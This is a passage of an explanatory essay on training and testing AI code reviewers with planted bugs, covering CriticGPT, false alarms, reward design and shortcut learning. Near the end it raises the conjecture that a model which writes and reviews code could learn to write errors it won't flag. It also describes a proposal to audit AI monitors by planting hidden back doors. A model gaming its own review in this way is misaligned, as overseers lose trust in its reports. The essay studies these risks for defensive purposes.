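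CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who didn't know who had written each review preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on code with real bugs that ChatGPT had made and a person had already spotted. The second comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because people can probably find a bug that another person has already found.

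McAleese and colleagues report that training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. The students who searched for Ts and Os did something similar when nearly all the planted letters were Ts. On real bugs, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, which had received more training. CriticGPT was more thorough and more accurate than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Planting bugs was still worthwhile, because critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both planted and real bugs.

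Reviews that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more trivial or nonexistent ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate reviews of each program and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem it highlighted. A larger bonus produced more thorough reviews with more spurious claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts made fewer spurious claims than the model alone did at a similar level of thoroughness. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

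### From planted bugs to real ones

Older bug detectors trained on planted bugs often scored above 90% in tests, but fewer than 10% of their reports on real software were correct, according to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022). The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between planted and real bugs. The rarity of real bugs could also explain much of it, since even a good detector's flags can be mostly false when its targets are rare, as in airport screening.

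*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether such training carries over to unfamiliar applications. An attacking model writes a useful change to a web application that hides a security weakness, which counts only if an automated attack on the application succeeds. A second model reviews the change. Training raised the reviewer's accuracy from 61% to 87% on the application it trained on. On four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, about a third as much.

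Pahwa and colleagues also trained a reviewer to search whole code repositories and tested it on 172 published reports of real vulnerabilities. It found 23 of them, up from seven before training, but the gain was modest because it still missed 149. A version trained on only one application found 18, which suggests that more varied planted weaknesses help. New planted weaknesses also help. When the attacker stopped improving, the reviewer of individual changes reached only 61% on the unfamiliar applications.

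Training a model to spot planted errors may not teach it to spot natural ones, even when the two are of the same kinds. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained small models to point them out by imitating examples, rather than through rewards. In multiplication problems, one model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of those that a version of the same model had made naturally. The planting program could reproduce 99% of these natural errors digit for digit. Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors depend on their context in ways that random planting doesn't capture. Another model recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication.

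Research on AI models that repair bugs suggests some remedies. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had one model alternately plant bugs and fix them, rewarding it for planting bugs that were difficult but not impossible to fix. The planted bugs became less and less realistic, and the model got better at repairing bugs made by AI models but worse at repairing bugs made by people. Mixing in 900 realistic bugs and rewarding planted bugs that resembled them raised the average repair rate by 7 percentage points over the original method, though the gain on bugs made by people was only 3.4 points.

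In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to programs and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 bugs, including these, gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections. Accidental bugs seem to be better training material, perhaps because they lack the artifacts of deliberately inserted ones.

Planted bugs can also make a reviewer look better in testing than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 AI models hardware designs to review. For 42 of the designs, the test included both a real bug, usually made by an AI code generator, and a planted one. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in nine of 504, so the planted bugs understated the miss rate for real bugs by a factor of about three.

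Software companies have better evidence about real misses than airports do, because a missed bug often causes trouble later and someone traces the trouble back to it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses such cases to test AI reviewers that may make up to five comments. The best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before adding the code to a project, but only 64.2% of the bugs they found afterwards. A company that trains its reviewer on planted bugs could use a similar test to check whether training has helped it catch the bugs that people tend to miss.

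### Over-flagging in models

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) show how a reward for repairing planted bugs can teach a model to find bugs that don't exist. They trained models to repair programs that each contained a planted one-line bug. One reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests. The other also depended on precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. They then asked the models to fix programs that were already correct, where the right response was to change nothing.

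| Size of model (parameters) | Correct programs left alone before training | After reward for passing tests | After reward that included precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 31% | 19% | 48% |
| 9 billion | 37% | 31% | 52% |
| 27 billion | 31% | 27% | 46% |

The models never saw a correct program during training, so the reward for passing tests gave them no reason to leave code alone. Adding precision to the reward made them edit more sparingly, with little change in how many buggy programs they repaired. They also fixed more problems in real code repositories. These models repaired code rather than reviewing it, but needless edits are much like false alarms.

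Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's. They gave two small models Python programs, half of them with a planted bug, and asked whether each was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward even if the program had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. One of the models could find such an input for a buggy program about 73.5% of the time. If the reward for "correct" is 1, the reward for a proven bug must be more than 1.36 (1/0.735) to make looking for one worthwhile for that model.

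When the reward for a proven bug was slightly below this amount, the model began calling buggy programs correct. At a reward of 2.7, it still called 79% of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At 4.1, that share fell to 45%. For the other model, tested at equivalent rewards, the share fell to 52% at the highest reward.

The criterion formula used for airport screeners predicts this. Half the programs were buggy, so if the model can't tell which programs have bugs, answering "buggy" earns 0.5 × 0.735 × 4.1, or about 1.5, on average, compared with 1 for "correct". At a payment of 2.7, the two answers earn about the same. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted a similar limit by measuring how training on buggy programs spilled over to correct ones. They tested each of these payments only once per model, but both models changed in the predicted direction. In another run, they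 trained one model only on buggy programs. After 30 rounds, it called none of the correct programs correct, compared with 80% before training.

A reward can also change a model's answers without destroying its ability to tell good items from bad. In a related logic task, the researchers rewarded models less for one of two answers until the models almost stopped giving it. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still separate the two kinds of problem. The reward had mainly shifted the models' criterion for choosing an answer, as payoffs often do in people.

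### Charging a model for false reports

Pahwa and colleagues subtract a penalty for each false alarm and adjust it during training to keep the false alarm rate below a limit. Their reviewer got better at both catching weaknesses and passing clean changes, so it wasn't simply flagging more changes. On the familiar application, it caught 84% of weaknesses and wrongly flagged 10% of clean changes. If one change in 100 had a weakness, fewer than 8% of its flags would be correct. A false alarm rate that looks low in a test with equal numbers of good and bad items can be far too high in real use, when bad items are rare.

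*SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a simpler reward rule for a model that judges code written by AI agents. The code has no planted bugs. The model gains one point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong one. This discourages indiscriminate flagging, but it penalizes a missed bug no more than a false alarm.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI later put into service. They don't mention planted bugs in its training, but their rule for deciding which findings to report would suit a model trained on them. The value of a report is

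P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug found early saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking any report takes five, and a false alarm wastes another five. A report is worth making if it is more than about 15% likely to be correct. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues say that a checker used only to train a code-writing model can be more sensitive, since its main job is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

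Tests of AI reviewers need similar rules. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Pooling reports can only raise the catch rate, so the 93 catches may have come with many false alarms. *FLAWS* (2025), which also plants errors in scientific papers, lets a model return at most ten passages and limits their length, so the model can't score well by highlighting most of the paper.

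Giving credit only when the reviewer identifies the actual error also helps. In Mahmud's study, one model labelled 74% of buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. However, requiring proof can also make a model miss more errors. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a reward under which a model had to name the type of vulnerability to get full credit for reporting one, but only had to say that safe code was safe. The model began to miss far more vulnerabilities. If reporting an error takes more work than calling the code safe, the reward for a correct report has to be large enough to compensate.

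### Do models learn the marks of planting?

Planted bugs can carry obvious signs of being planted. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), the least realistic ones came with invented comments that justified the sabotage. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) tells the model that plants bugs not to leave comments such as "introduce bug here". Removing the obvious signs may be enough to fool people, since *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. But a model trained on thousands of examples might pick up patterns that experts miss.

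OpenAI checked whether the inserted bugs had giveaways by training separate models to tell whether contractors had altered a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the bugs had no trivial giveaway. Larger ones did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs themselves rather than giveaways. CriticGPT didn't seem to depend on the same clues as these models. In the 10% of cases where the largest of them was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

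Other training has taught models shortcuts. When the only safe examples used to train *VulnLLM-R* were repaired versions of vulnerable code, the model could learn to look for the few lines that a repair adds. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) concludes that detectors trained on C and C++ had memorised surface features such as function names and then raised false alarms in other languages. To guard against shortcuts, Pahwa and colleagues had the same model write both the clean and the vulnerable changes, so that writing style would not reveal which were vulnerable. A classifier given only the size and layout of the changes scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

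Shortcut learning is therefore well documented in models that detect bugs. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that a model rewarded for finding planted bugs will learn to rely on traces of the planting. The evidence is stronger for over-flagging and for neglect of errors that are rarely planted, since researchers have observed both in training.

Some other effects seen in human reviewers may not carry over to models at all. A model doesn't lose attention as a tired screener does, but it can have too little time to search. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries with one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. Its operator could fix this by allowing more lookups, without any reward.

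The tip-off also has an AI counterpart, though it too remains a conjecture. If the same model writes and reviews code, training might teach it to write errors that it won't flag. OpenAI's code writer and reviewer share an underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for this effect. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of those on human-written ones. The researchers saw no sign that oversight had weakened, but acknowledged having no clean way to measure it.

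### People who check AI output

As AI models write more code, people increasingly review it for mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which people supervised a coding agent whose work contained planted defects that caused no visible failure. In one task, the program ignored customers' refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers traced 71 attempts at such tasks. In 35, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, though some still missed it. In five others, they investigated a plausible but unrelated risk. Participants did better in the second round.

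*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what is probably the same study, with 36 participants. Participants missed defects but felt confident because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could reveal the defects. A bonus for catches might persuade such people to check more, but it wouldn't teach them which test to run. Feedback on the planted defects they missed would be a better start.

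No published scheme from 2025 or 2026 seems to base pay, certification or dismissal on how many planted errors a person catches in AI output, though companies may do this privately. The nearest case is a bonus for people who compare chatbot answers, which depends on their results on gold questions (questions with known answers) and rewards choosing the better answer rather than finding an error.

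*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a way to test the reviewers at companies that use AI to do AI research. AI monitors already check most of this work and pass suspicious cases to people. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the AI agents' work and report the share that neither the monitors nor the people caught. According to the paper, nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

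That figure would show whether the whole system works, but not how well a particular reviewer performs. If the monitors caught 95% of 200 planted flaws, only ten would be left for all the human reviewers to find, far too few to decide anyone's bonus. A company could collect more evidence by planting some flaws after the monitoring stage, so that only people could catch them. If regulators judged companies by the published figure, managers would have a reason to plant easy flaws, so an outside team should choose the flaws.
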